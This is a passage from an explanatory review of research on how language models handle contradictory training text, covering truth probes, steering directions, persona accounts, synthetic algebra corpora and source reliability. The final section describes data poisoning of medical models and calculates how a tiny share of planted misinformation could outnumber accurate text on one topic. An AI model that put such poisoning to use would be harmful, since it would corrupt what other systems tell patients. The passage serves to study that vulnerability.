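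Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, turns a yes-no question into two statements. From "Is the Earth flat?" it makes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". The researchers run both through the model and record the activations. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and an algorithm adjusts the probe to reduce the average of

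L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term penalises inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The right-hand term penalises a lack of confidence. Without it, the probe could reach a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. For the question about the Earth, some possible results are:

| p⁺ ("Yes, flat") | p⁻ ("No, not flat") | Consistency term | Confidence term | L |
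|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A probe that classified both claims as true would score very badly. But L is the same whether the probe confidently answers "flat" or "not flat". The method is informative because a single set of weights has to work for hundreds of questions at once, so the probe needs a direction that separates nearly all the pairs. Even then, the formula does not show which end of that direction means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one.

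Across ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one option. A probe that used human labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tested the effect of putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the researchers note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, and the result does not establish that the model kept track of the truth while giving false answers. Several of the question sets also had little to do with facts about the world. One, for example, asked whether a film review was positive. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes later tests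 in which unsupervised probes failed when truth was not the most prominent difference between statements.

Azaria and Mitchell used only factual statements, labelled true or false. They assembled 6,084 on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. One false statement was "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density". They trained a small neural network on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so the network could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. For OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, the best results came from the 20th of its 32 layers, with 81% on cities but only 61% on animals. When the researchers instead gave this model a few labelled examples and asked it whether statements were true, it did little better than chance, at about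 54%.

They also explain why a model might write something that its activations would later show to be false. A model cannot take back words it has already written. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural way to begin a sentence, since Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but few endings would make the sentence true. GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, although it is the second largest.

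*LUMOS* (2026) still uses their method, answering multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and selecting the highest. However, *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts that the original classifier did not work on statements containing "not", and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues more broadly that such signals depend on superficial resemblance between statements.

### Changing a model's answer by shifting its activations

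Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed the experiments in *The Geometry of Truth* with the problem of negation in mind. They studied three sizes of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on simple statements that were clearly true or false. One set was about which country a city is in, another was about the English meanings of Spanish words, and two more were comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They made further sets by negating the statements about cities and words, and by joining pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

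The negated sets are important because they separate truth from likelihood. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the largest model gave it was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities, but −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country was France, which makes the statement false. A probe that detected only likely text would therefore get many negated statements wrong. To check this, the researchers trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some of the factual sets, whereas probes trained on number comparisons scored over 95% on Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. Numbers and Spanish words have so little in common that this is fairly strong evidence of a shared signal.

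The signal was more general in larger models and later layers. In the 13-billion-weight model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the largest model they separated along the same direction. Ordinary and negated city statements also separated in opposite directions in the early layers of the 13-billion-weight model, and in the same direction in later layers. The researchers suggest that early layers represent something like a close association between two words, such as "Beijing" and "China", and that later layers compute something closer to truth.

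To find out whether the model uses the signal, Marks and Tegmark intervened on it. They calculated a direction θ by taking the average activations for true statements and subtracting the average for false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

They then gave the model a prompt with two Spanish words and their supposed meanings, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement for it to label. As the model processed the new statement, they added θ to its activations at the end of the statement if it was false, and subtracted θ if it was true. They measured how far this moved the gap between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. If the gap averages +0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and adding θ moves the false ones to +0.4, the intervention has covered 0.8 of the distance and scores 0.8. A score of 0 would mean no effect, and 1 would mean that the model labelled false statements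 TRUE as confidently as it did true ones.

| Statements used to calculate θ | 13 billion weights: false to true | True to false | 70 billion weights: false to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, ordinary and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Numbers, larger and smaller | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction calculated from the locations of cities thus almost completely reversed the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary. This shows that the signal affected the answers, which a probe alone cannot show. The bottom row complicates this result, because a direction that had nothing to do with facts also moved the answers a good deal, especially from false to true. The researchers think this may be because truth and likelihood are so closely correlated (0.95) for the Spanish statements, but they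 leave the question open. They also accept that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with such simple, uncontroversial statements.

### What the view predicts for flat-Earth text

Suppose a base model receives the opening pages of a flat-Earth pamphlet. Its training rewards accurate continuation, so it should write that the Earth is a disc and that Antarctica is a wall of ice around the edge. The truth-marking view predicts that the model's activations at the end of each sentence will still lie on the false side of a truth direction, even one that researchers calculated from statements about cities or Spanish words. On Ravfogel and colleagues' account, the mark would even help to produce the text, because a model that had marked the pamphlet's early claims as false would lower the probability of true endings for the later ones.

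*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) provides evidence for something similar in a more artificial setting. It reports that a probe could recover the true answer perfectly from activations in a task that prescribed which answer to give. It also warns against fitting a probe only on examples in which the prescribed answer is the true one, because the labels for "true" and "prescribed" are then identical and the probe could learn to detect either.

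A gap between a probe's results and a model's output would also need careful interpretation. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes often beat a model's answers because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions, not because they found more confident, correct answers. That explanation is less likely to apply to the shape of the Earth, where a large model's uncertainty should be low, so the pamphlet would be a good test. If the signal moved to the true side once the model had read a few pages, it would be following what the pamphlet's author asserts, and the truth-marking view would have failed on the example that started the argument.

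## The view that models learn who says what

The speaker view starts from the fact that a flat-Earth pamphlet and an astronomy textbook can each be consistent, even though they contradict each other. Writers mostly stick to their own opinions, at least for a few pages, so working out what kind of person is writing and what such a person would say helps a model predict the next sentence. A model that could do this for every kind of author would not need its own opinion about the shape of the Earth.

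### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. The three types are equally common. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author, without a label for the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them.

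The articles the network then wrote contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's did. Of the network's articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. But partway through an article, a probe could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

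He concludes that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, we have no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any statement, including the statement that the Earth is flat. In his view, only the authors it models have beliefs.

The encyclopedia makes this conclusion easy to reach, because nothing makes the A-type authors right and the B-type authors wrong. In a real corpus, most authors agree about most things because they are describing the same world. So the experiment shows that a network can learn what different authors believe when there is no truth to learn, but not that it would ignore the truth if there were one.

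### How a remark about faked photographs changes the next word

In the 98-to-2 corpus described earlier, nothing indicated who was writing. Suppose now that a corpus has a million passages about the Earth and that flat-Earthers wrote 2% of them, or 20,000. One in 50 of their passages contains a remark that NASA faked its photographs, which makes 400. Among the other 980,000 passages, only one in 10,000 contains the remark, which makes 98. The remark is 200 times likelier from a flat-Earther, and flat-Earthers wrote 400 of the 498 passages that contain it. Bayes' rule gives the same result without the counting:

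P(flat-Earther | remark) = (0.02 × 200) / (0.02 × 200 + 0.98 × 1) = 4 / 4.98 ≈ 0.80

If flat-Earthers always complete "the Earth is" with "flat" and everyone else completes it with "round", the probability that a good predictor should give "flat" is the probability that the author is a flat-Earther. Each further clue multiplies the odds that the author is a flat-Earther by its own factor, provided that the clues are independent of one another among authors of each type.

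| What comes before "the Earth is" | How many times likelier from a flat-Earther | Probability on "flat" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 1 | 2% |
| The remark about faked photographs | 200 | 80% |
| The remark and another clue, 10 times likelier from a flat-Earther | 2,000 | 98% |
| A textbook exercise, 50 times likelier from anyone else | 1/50 | 0.04% |

A single model could make all four predictions without being changed. It has learned how common each kind of author is and what each kind tends to write, and these facts do not contradict one another.

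A defender of the probabilities-only view could do this arithmetic without mentioning authors, by counting how often "flat" follows the remark. The speaker view also claims that a model connects many habits of writing to one kind of author, and so can use what an author writes on one subject to predict what they will write on another. Andreas imagines a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people have written this, so a model has to predict what else such a person might believe.

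Some evidence suggests that real models do this. Andreas points to an experiment in the TruthfulQA study that varied the text before the questions. With a standard introduction, the model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. This rose to 58% when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the introductions contained information about the test questions, so the model must have been able to give many true answers that it did not give by default.

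### Characters without an actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. They add that the comparison with an actor is misleading in one respect, because every character that fits the conversation so far remains possible, rather than one being fixed in advance.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. A person who had picked an object at the start would name the same one each time. Similarly, a model that has read only the remark about faked photographs is not committed to continuing as a flat-Earther. If it draws its words at random, it will do so about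 four times in five.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the underlying model has no beliefs of its own, though it can play characters who have them. They still distinguish several ways a chatbot can say something false, and suggest how to tell these apart. If it is making things up, its answers will vary widely when regenerated. If it is playing an honest character but has false information in its weights, it will give much the same answer every time. A chatbot playing a liar may also be consistent within one conversation, but its answers will change depending on what the listener knows.

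Their example of an honest mistake is a model that names France, the 2018 winner, as the current football World Cup champion because its training ended before the 2022 tournament. They prefer to say that the character believes this and the model does not. But the false information is in the weights, available to every well-informed character the model plays, so it looks a good deal like a mistake by the model as a whole.

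### Whether truthful authors form a group

If a model can recognise kinds of author, it might recognise reliable ones. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models distinguish true from false in this way. Truthful authors share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can therefore group them into one persona (a type of author whose writing it can imitate), even if no single author is right about everything.

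They tested this on Alpaca, an early open assistant, using questions from TruthfulQA. A probe that read the model's activations after the question, before it began to answer, could predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe scored about 65% on F1, a measure similar to accuracy, which is only modestly better than guessing.

They then trained Alpaca further on 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164, which were about unrelated facts. They also tested it on a separate set of 83 questions about common misconceptions.

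| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic grading | TruthfulQA, graded by the researchers | Other misconceptions, graded by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |

Learning that blood type has no influence on personality teaches a model nothing about the climate, so Joshi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change of persona. The evidence is stronger for the untruthful persona than for the truthful one. On the separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score by only five points, with a margin of error of about ten, while untruthful training lowered it by 23. The researchers also acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could improve by learning to answer "no" without becoming more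 truthful in general.

To find out where such personas come from, they trained small networks on equations labelled with the "agent" who wrote them. Each operator had a correct meaning and an incorrect one. For instance, the correct meaning might be addition, so that applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 5, and the incorrect one subtraction, which gives 1. In one version of the experiment, agents A and B were usually right about all four operators and agent C was usually wrong about them. The training data also included equations from agent G, who was usually right, and agent D, who was usually wrong, but these equations used only three of the operators. On the fourth, the network predicted right answers for G and wrong ones for D.

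In another version, A, B and C were each right about only two operators, with little overlap, so there was no truthful group. The network predicted wrong answers from G on the fourth operator, even though G was the most truthful agent on the other three. The known agent most like G was wrong about that operator, and the network apparently based its prediction on that similarity.

This supports the speaker view more than a preference for truth. The network learned which agents grouped together, but nothing in the equations themselves marked A and B as the honest ones, because the researchers chose at random which meaning of each operator counted as correct.

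Joshi and colleagues also looked for both the right and the wrong answer inside the network just before it wrote one. A probe recovered the right answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the wrong one in 79% to 96%, whichever agent was supposedly writing. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation scored below 48%. The network seemed to compute both answers and then output the one that matched the agent. In this small setting, a network had learned two contradictory claims and which agent makes each.

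### How post-training selects a usual speaker

A model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant persona, which becomes the usual speaker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this account for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they say the idea is not new. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this way of thinking as central to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

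In one version of the account, post-training continues the Bayesian reasoning described above. Each answer that developers reward is evidence about who the assistant is, and it raises the probability of characters who would have answered that way. This would explain some odd results, such as a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and also began to say that the United States has 38 states. A writer in the late nineteenth century might have said both, but the two have little else in common. By the same reasoning, rewarding answers typical of a well-informed person would be enough to make an assistant say that the Earth is round, even if developers never taught it that specifically. The model could still write as a flat-Earther if someone asked for a story.

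In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each, to see how the assistant relates to a model's other characters. The roles differed mainly along a range from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to professional ones, such as a consultant or a reviewer, with the default assistant at the professional extreme. In the one model whose base version they could compare, the main differences were nearly the same before post-training. They also found that emotional conversations, or questions about the model's own nature, could pull a model away from the assistant, and they conclude that post-training ties a model to it "only loosely". They measured character and behaviour, so their results don't show whether a model pulled away from the assistant would also change its beliefs about the shape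 of the Earth.

Some evidence suggests that post-training does more than choose a speaker. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to give it a dice problem or ask for help poisoning a city's water. Although the model was completing the user's words, it gave the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the base model typically gave each result about half the time. So the assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote for the user. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the assistant's traits leak into other characters, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

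### Whose belief it is that the Earth is round

When an assistant says that the Earth is round, it could be expressing the model's belief or only a character's. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs". In an online debate recounted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he adds that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey replied by asking what the model is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, since it seems odd to say that it realizes Kennedy.

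In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider what would count as a mind in a language model, if anything does. Their best candidates are a single running instance of the model, a persona within that instance, and a persona across instances. None of these is the whole model with all its possible characters, so under any of them, a flat-Earther in one conversation and an assistant in another need not be one mind contradicting itself.

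In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each of many cases, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease and whether to test for it. For the most capable models, a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, predicted the answers well. A model with its own belief would behave this way, but so would a model that consistently played one sensible character, so the consistency does not show whose belief it is.

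### Whether knowing who is reliable requires knowing what is true

The main objection to the speaker view is that it tries to do without a record of what is right but may need one. If a model groups authors by reliability, it must somehow keep track of who gets things right, and that seems to require such a record.

One reply is that a model might need only style to predict what an author will say. It could learn that people who write formally and cite journals tend to agree with one another, and continue their text accordingly, without representing any of their claims as true. Joshi and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the features behind their truthful persona relate to truth or are only superficial. But style is an unreliable guide, since a well-produced flat-Earth book may look just like a textbook. A model that also compared an author's claims with facts it had stored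 would predict the rest of the book better.

The earlier argument for storing facts applies here too, since a model could use one set of facts for all reliable authors and store only the exceptions for everyone else. Such a model would have learned who says what partly by learning what is true. The speaker view and the truth-marking view would then both be true of the same model, which would use the truth mark to help identify the speaker. Only the stronger claim, that the model contains nothing beyond its characters' opinions, would be false.

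To separate the two views, researchers need cases in which an unreliable speaker says something true or a reliable one says something false. They could write a true statement in the style of a conspiracy website and a false one in the style of a textbook, then check whether the internal signal follows the style or the truth of the statement. They could also vary the reliability of sources in the corpus while keeping the style the same. The flat-Earth pamphlet described earlier would be another test. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, report that prompting a model to play historical figures changed what it said but barely changed the signal. This supports the view that models mark truth independently of the speaker. But the models had already been post-trained, so the signal might instead reflect the assistant's opinions, still present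 while the model plays someone else. Repeating the test on a base model, which has no usual speaker, would help to rule that out.

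## What a model learns when its training text says both

If the probabilities-only view is right, a model trained on equal numbers of flat-Earth and round-Earth statements, with no other clues, will give each claim about half the probability. Krestnikov tested this on algebra and arithmetic, where a program can generate thousands of problems and check every answer. He posted his results in March 2026 and has since revised them heavily.

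### Errors that differ at random

One of his problems is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and arrives at 2x + 15. The main corpora also give each problem a wrong solution. In one version the errors are random, so a single step contains a plausible slip and the answer might be 2x + 11. In another the errors are coherent, because the wrong solutions to every problem of the same type follow one false rule. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer here is 2x + 5. The models learned from these corpora alone, so they could not have picked up the right rules anywhere else. They had between 3.5 million and 3.08 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

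One way to test whether a model prefers the truth is to compare the probabilities it gives to a correct solution and a wrong one. In a model with 86 million weights, the correct solution was more probable in 87.4% of comparisons against random errors. This doesn't by itself show a preference for the truth, because a model that only matched the frequencies in its training text could score higher. Suppose half the solutions in that text are correct and the rest are split evenly among five possible errors for each problem. Such a model would give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 10%, so the correct answer would win every comparison even though half of the model's probability is on wrong answers.

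Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with everything his error generator could have written:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors]

For the frequency-matching model, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 no matter how many forms the error can take.

| Measure | Frequency matching, five possible errors | Krestnikov's 86-million-weight model |
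|---|---|---|
| How often the correct answer beats one error | 100% | 87.4% |
| Correct answer's part of the probability, against one error | 83% | 77.6% |
| Correct answer's share, against all possible errors | 50% | 59.0% |

The real preference is therefore nine percentage points, not 37. A separately built corpus, in which each problem appears only once, either solved correctly or not, gave 59.4%. Results for smaller models differed between the two corpora. On the second corpus, the preference appeared from 12 million weights upwards. On the main one, the share was below half at every smaller size and only 18.6% at 3.5 million weights. This doesn't mean that small models prefer falsehoods, since in a related test a model with 3.5 million weights trained only on correct solutions still had a share of just 64%, because it had not learned the mathematics well.

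Even the nine points may be partly an artefact, because the share ignores any probability on errors the generator never makes. A model that put 50% on the correct answer, 35% on the generator's possible errors and 15% on other errors would score 59%, even though it split its probability equally between right and wrong. Models with 86 million weights trained only on correct solutions scored close to 100%, which is reassuring, but Krestnikov accepts that this does not rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

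The preference remained when wrong solutions outnumbered right ones. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct solutions' share would have been 20% if the model had simply matched their frequency. It was 36%, or 31% when he compared only solutions of equal length. So a model can favor a true answer more than its frequency would suggest if the false answers differ from one another.

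A model that always writes its most likely answer also does better when the errors in its training text are scattered. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of five wrong answers 10%, it will always write the correct one, even though it has only matched the frequencies in its training text. Models with 86 million weights solved 52.8% of the test problems when they wrote their own solutions after training on random errors, compared with 35.5% after training on coherent errors. That gap alone is not evidence of a preference for truth.

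### Errors that agree with one another

The preference for correct answers disappeared when the errors were coherent. The correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% in the main corpora, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to differences in the length of the solutions. The share was 50.1% for a model with 86 million weights trained on the corpus without repeated problems.

When the two systems were no longer equally common, the more common one prevailed. The table shows results for the smallest model, which has 3.5 million weights. Comparing answers in pairs is fair here because a coherent rule allows only one wrong answer to each problem.

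| Correct solutions in the corpus | False solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the model favoured the false one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 60% | 72% |
| 30% | 70% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% |

A model that perfectly matched the frequencies in its training text would give the false answer a 60% probability on every problem, so it would prefer the false answer in 100% of pairs. The 72% figure therefore doesn't show that the model exaggerates the majority. It is probably below 100% because such a small model is noisy. The important result is that a modest majority was enough to make the model usually prefer the false system.

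In another experiment Krestnikov changed how wrong answers in the corpus were chosen. For example, a fixed table might make the answer too large by 3 when the first number ends in 4, with different offsets for other last digits. In a problem that includes 14 × 6, the corpus would then have 87 instead of 84. A model can learn this pattern and predict which wrong answer will appear. He scored all the models in this experiment, except those with one false rule, against the same set of about 17 or 18 possible errors per problem.

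| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | Correct answer's share, 418 million to 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

So the correct answer has an advantage only when the model can't predict the wrong one. Choosing errors by a fixed procedure made no difference if the model had not learned the procedure. The shares below 50% are harder to interpret. At 474 million weights, the correct answer still held about 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer the corpus used. The rest of the shortfall came from other wrong answers, so the model may just have been less sure of the mathematics.

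Krestnikov's revised paper withdraws three claims from its first version. One was that a model prefers the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated to describe. In corpora that mixed several false rules, going from two rules to ten raised the correct answer's win rate in pairwise comparisons from 79% to 90%, but its share of the probability fell from 48% to 39%. The apparent effect came from splitting the probability of false answers among more rules. The other two claims were that coherent errors do better than correct answers and that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors.

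One of his own results is an exception that he can't fully explain. The correct answer beat a single false rule that was constructed differently, with a share of 55.6% in a model with 86 million weights. So it would be too strong to say that any consistent falsehood does as well as the truth.

This is one author's preprint on synthetic mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial systems. He also tested ordinary prose by changing the names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When he replaced a given name the same way every time, models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. This agrees with the mathematical results, though he could not apply the share measure properly to most of this text.

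The results mostly support the probabilities-only view, because the models showed no general preference for the truth. Frequency alone can't explain why the models handled random and coherent errors differently when both were equally common, but how much the errors agree with one another is still a statistical property of the text.

### Which kind of error a flat Earth is

This result about algebra may not carry over to flat-Earth text, so applying it here is inference. Flat-Earth writers agree on the Earth's shape, so "flat" looks like a coherent error, and the experiments suggest that a model should favor whichever claim is more common. They agree less about everything else. The pamphlet described earlier has a disc with a wall of ice around its edge, whereas the short story by zephyr-7b-alpha began from an infinite plane. These accounts imply different answers about what lies beyond Antarctica.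 If flat-Earth writers disagree enough on such questions, their answers are more like random errors, and a model should favor the true answer somewhat more than its frequency in the text would predict.

A flat Earth also conflicts with other information in the corpus, such as flight times and eclipses. But in most of the mathematical corpora, a student who always used the false rule would never encounter a contradiction. Krestnikov tried a variant with chained verification, and the correct answer beat coherent errors more often. He did not measure the share in that variant, so it is unclear whether the extra checks produced a real preference.

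### Style and agreement with the majority

Right and wrong solutions look alike in the algebra corpora, but flat-Earth pages often look different from textbooks, and appearance can affect which claim a model learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave them contradictory biographies. Olivia Hamilton, for example, might be born in Nanjing in 2012 in a newspaper-style biography and in Paris in 1803 in one that began "Once upon a time". Each version appeared in five wordings, so both were equally frequent. The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model further on both versions and compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the conflicting facts.

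| Styles compared | How often the model favoured the fact in the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The effect is modest on average and varies with the kind of fact. Newspaper style won 80% of the comparisons with novels for birth dates but only 55% for employers. The style of the test statements did not explain the preference for newspapers, because newspaper facts still won 64.8% of the time when the researchers wrote those statements in the style of a novel. The preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger Pythia models.

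Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed contradictory biographies to two groups of invented newspapers, A and B. For some people, they added biographies with no source, which agreed with group A nine times as often as with group B. For the remaining people, each group's version appeared only once. The model came to prefer group A's version for these people too, even though nothing else in the training text supported it. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference.

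The same method could undo the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared after training in which the supporting biographies backed newspapers and novels equally often, and it reversed when they backed novels nine times as often.

So counting the sentences that say "flat" and "round" isn't enough. A model can favour a claim because its source agrees with the majority about other things, which would count against flat-Earth sites if their other claims were also in the minority. But the people in these biographies were fictional, so the model was favouring agreement and not truth. Li and colleagues also studied only additional training on synthetic text, and ran no controlled pretraining experiment to find out where the original preference for newspapers came from.

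### Learning which sources to trust

Newspaper names may carry associations from pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by marking sources with random six-character strings. They gave famous people aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "qwerty" marks the source and "xyz" is Cleopatra's alias. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz's occupation was "Queen". Definitions always agreed with these answers if they had the reliable marker and never did if they had the unreliable one. For example, an unreliable definition might give "abc" as an alias for Socrates, while every answer about abc described someone else.

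After training a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on this material, the researchers trained it on definitions of new aliases without any questions or answers, so the marker was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. In later tests, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable marker. The difference was small but clear over 20 repetitions with newly generated markers and aliases.

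The model learned to predict both kinds of definition essentially equally well, as measured by its training losses, but it made more use of one kind when it answered questions. Similarly, a model that has "learned" both shapes of the Earth could reproduce flat-Earth sentences perfectly and still make little use of them elsewhere, which loss figures alone would not reveal.

Trust in a source could also outweigh direct evidence. In a variation, some wrong definitions had the generally reliable marker and some right ones had the generally unreliable marker. When the markers were informative enough, the model relied more on the wrong definitions with the reliable marker than on the right ones with the unreliable marker, even though the training text included questions and answers that contradicted the wrong definitions.

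Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the model may come to treat the markers as if they meant "the following statement is true" or "the following statement is false". That would combine the truth-marking view with the speaker view, since the model would use a source's record to decide how to treat its next claim. But when the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new marker than on those with the reliable one, a result that complicates this account and that they couldn't explain. The preference for the reliable source also became noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights. Smaller experiments, including most of those on algebra, may therefore underestimate how much a larger model learns about its sources.

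### Two contradictory facts inside one model

A model that favors one of two conflicting claims may still retain the other. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for both claims inside four models with 1 to 4 billion weights. They trained each model on biographies of 2,000 fictional people, half of whom had a second biography that named a different university or employer. They also trained a comparison copy of each model on the same people without the contradictory second biographies.

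For people with two biographies, the models gave the second biography's version about half the time, as one would expect if neither version had an advantage and small chance events in training decided each case.

The researchers then checked which word each layer would have predicted if processing had stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell at the same rate in both copies until layer 40. After that, it kept falling in the comparison copy but rose in the copy trained on contradictions, as a rival answer gained probability. In the other three models, the conflict also appeared only in the last few layers.

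Pham and colleagues tested whether a model that had given the second version could still produce the first. They identified the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that contributed most to the first version, and multiplied their output by five. This switched the answer to the first version in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. So the model still contained the version it had not given, and a fairly small change could make the model produce it.

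The same intervention worked less well on contradictions about real subjects, which came from DynamicQA, a dataset that includes facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. The models were trained on texts that stated a fact and on altered copies that contradicted it. Strengthening the relevant heads then switched the answer in 48% to 78% of cases. The researchers think real facts are harder to change because the model has already seen them in many uncontrolled contexts during pretraining.

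The researchers found little sign of a common mechanism that resolves contradictions. When they intervened only on attention heads that were important for at least half of the people, they switched at most 52% of the answers about fictional people and 29% of those about real subjects. They suggest that separate sets of components retrieve the competing facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer. Their search was fairly coarse and left out the layers between the attention components, which earlier research has linked to storing facts. It also could not have found a preference for truth in the fictional biographies, because neither version was true.

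If the same is true of the Earth's shape, a model trained on both claims may contain both, and the prompt may affect which is stronger. That would support the literal claim that models can learn both, but it would not mean that a model relies on both when it answers a question about navigation.

### A little misinformation in a large corpus

In real corpora, the proportion of false claims is not controlled and may be tiny. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested whether a small amount of medical misinformation could still affect a model. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when they made misinformation 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

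If a model follows frequency, even one part in 100,000 of its training text can matter, because the relevant frequency is the one among statements on the same subject. In C4, the corpus of 156 billion tokens described earlier, that share is about 1.6 million tokens, enough for roughly 3,000 articles of 500 tokens each. Suppose all of them made the same false claim about a medicine that appears in only 1,000 accurate articles. The false claim would then be three times as common as the true one, although the articles making it would be only 0.001% of the corpus.

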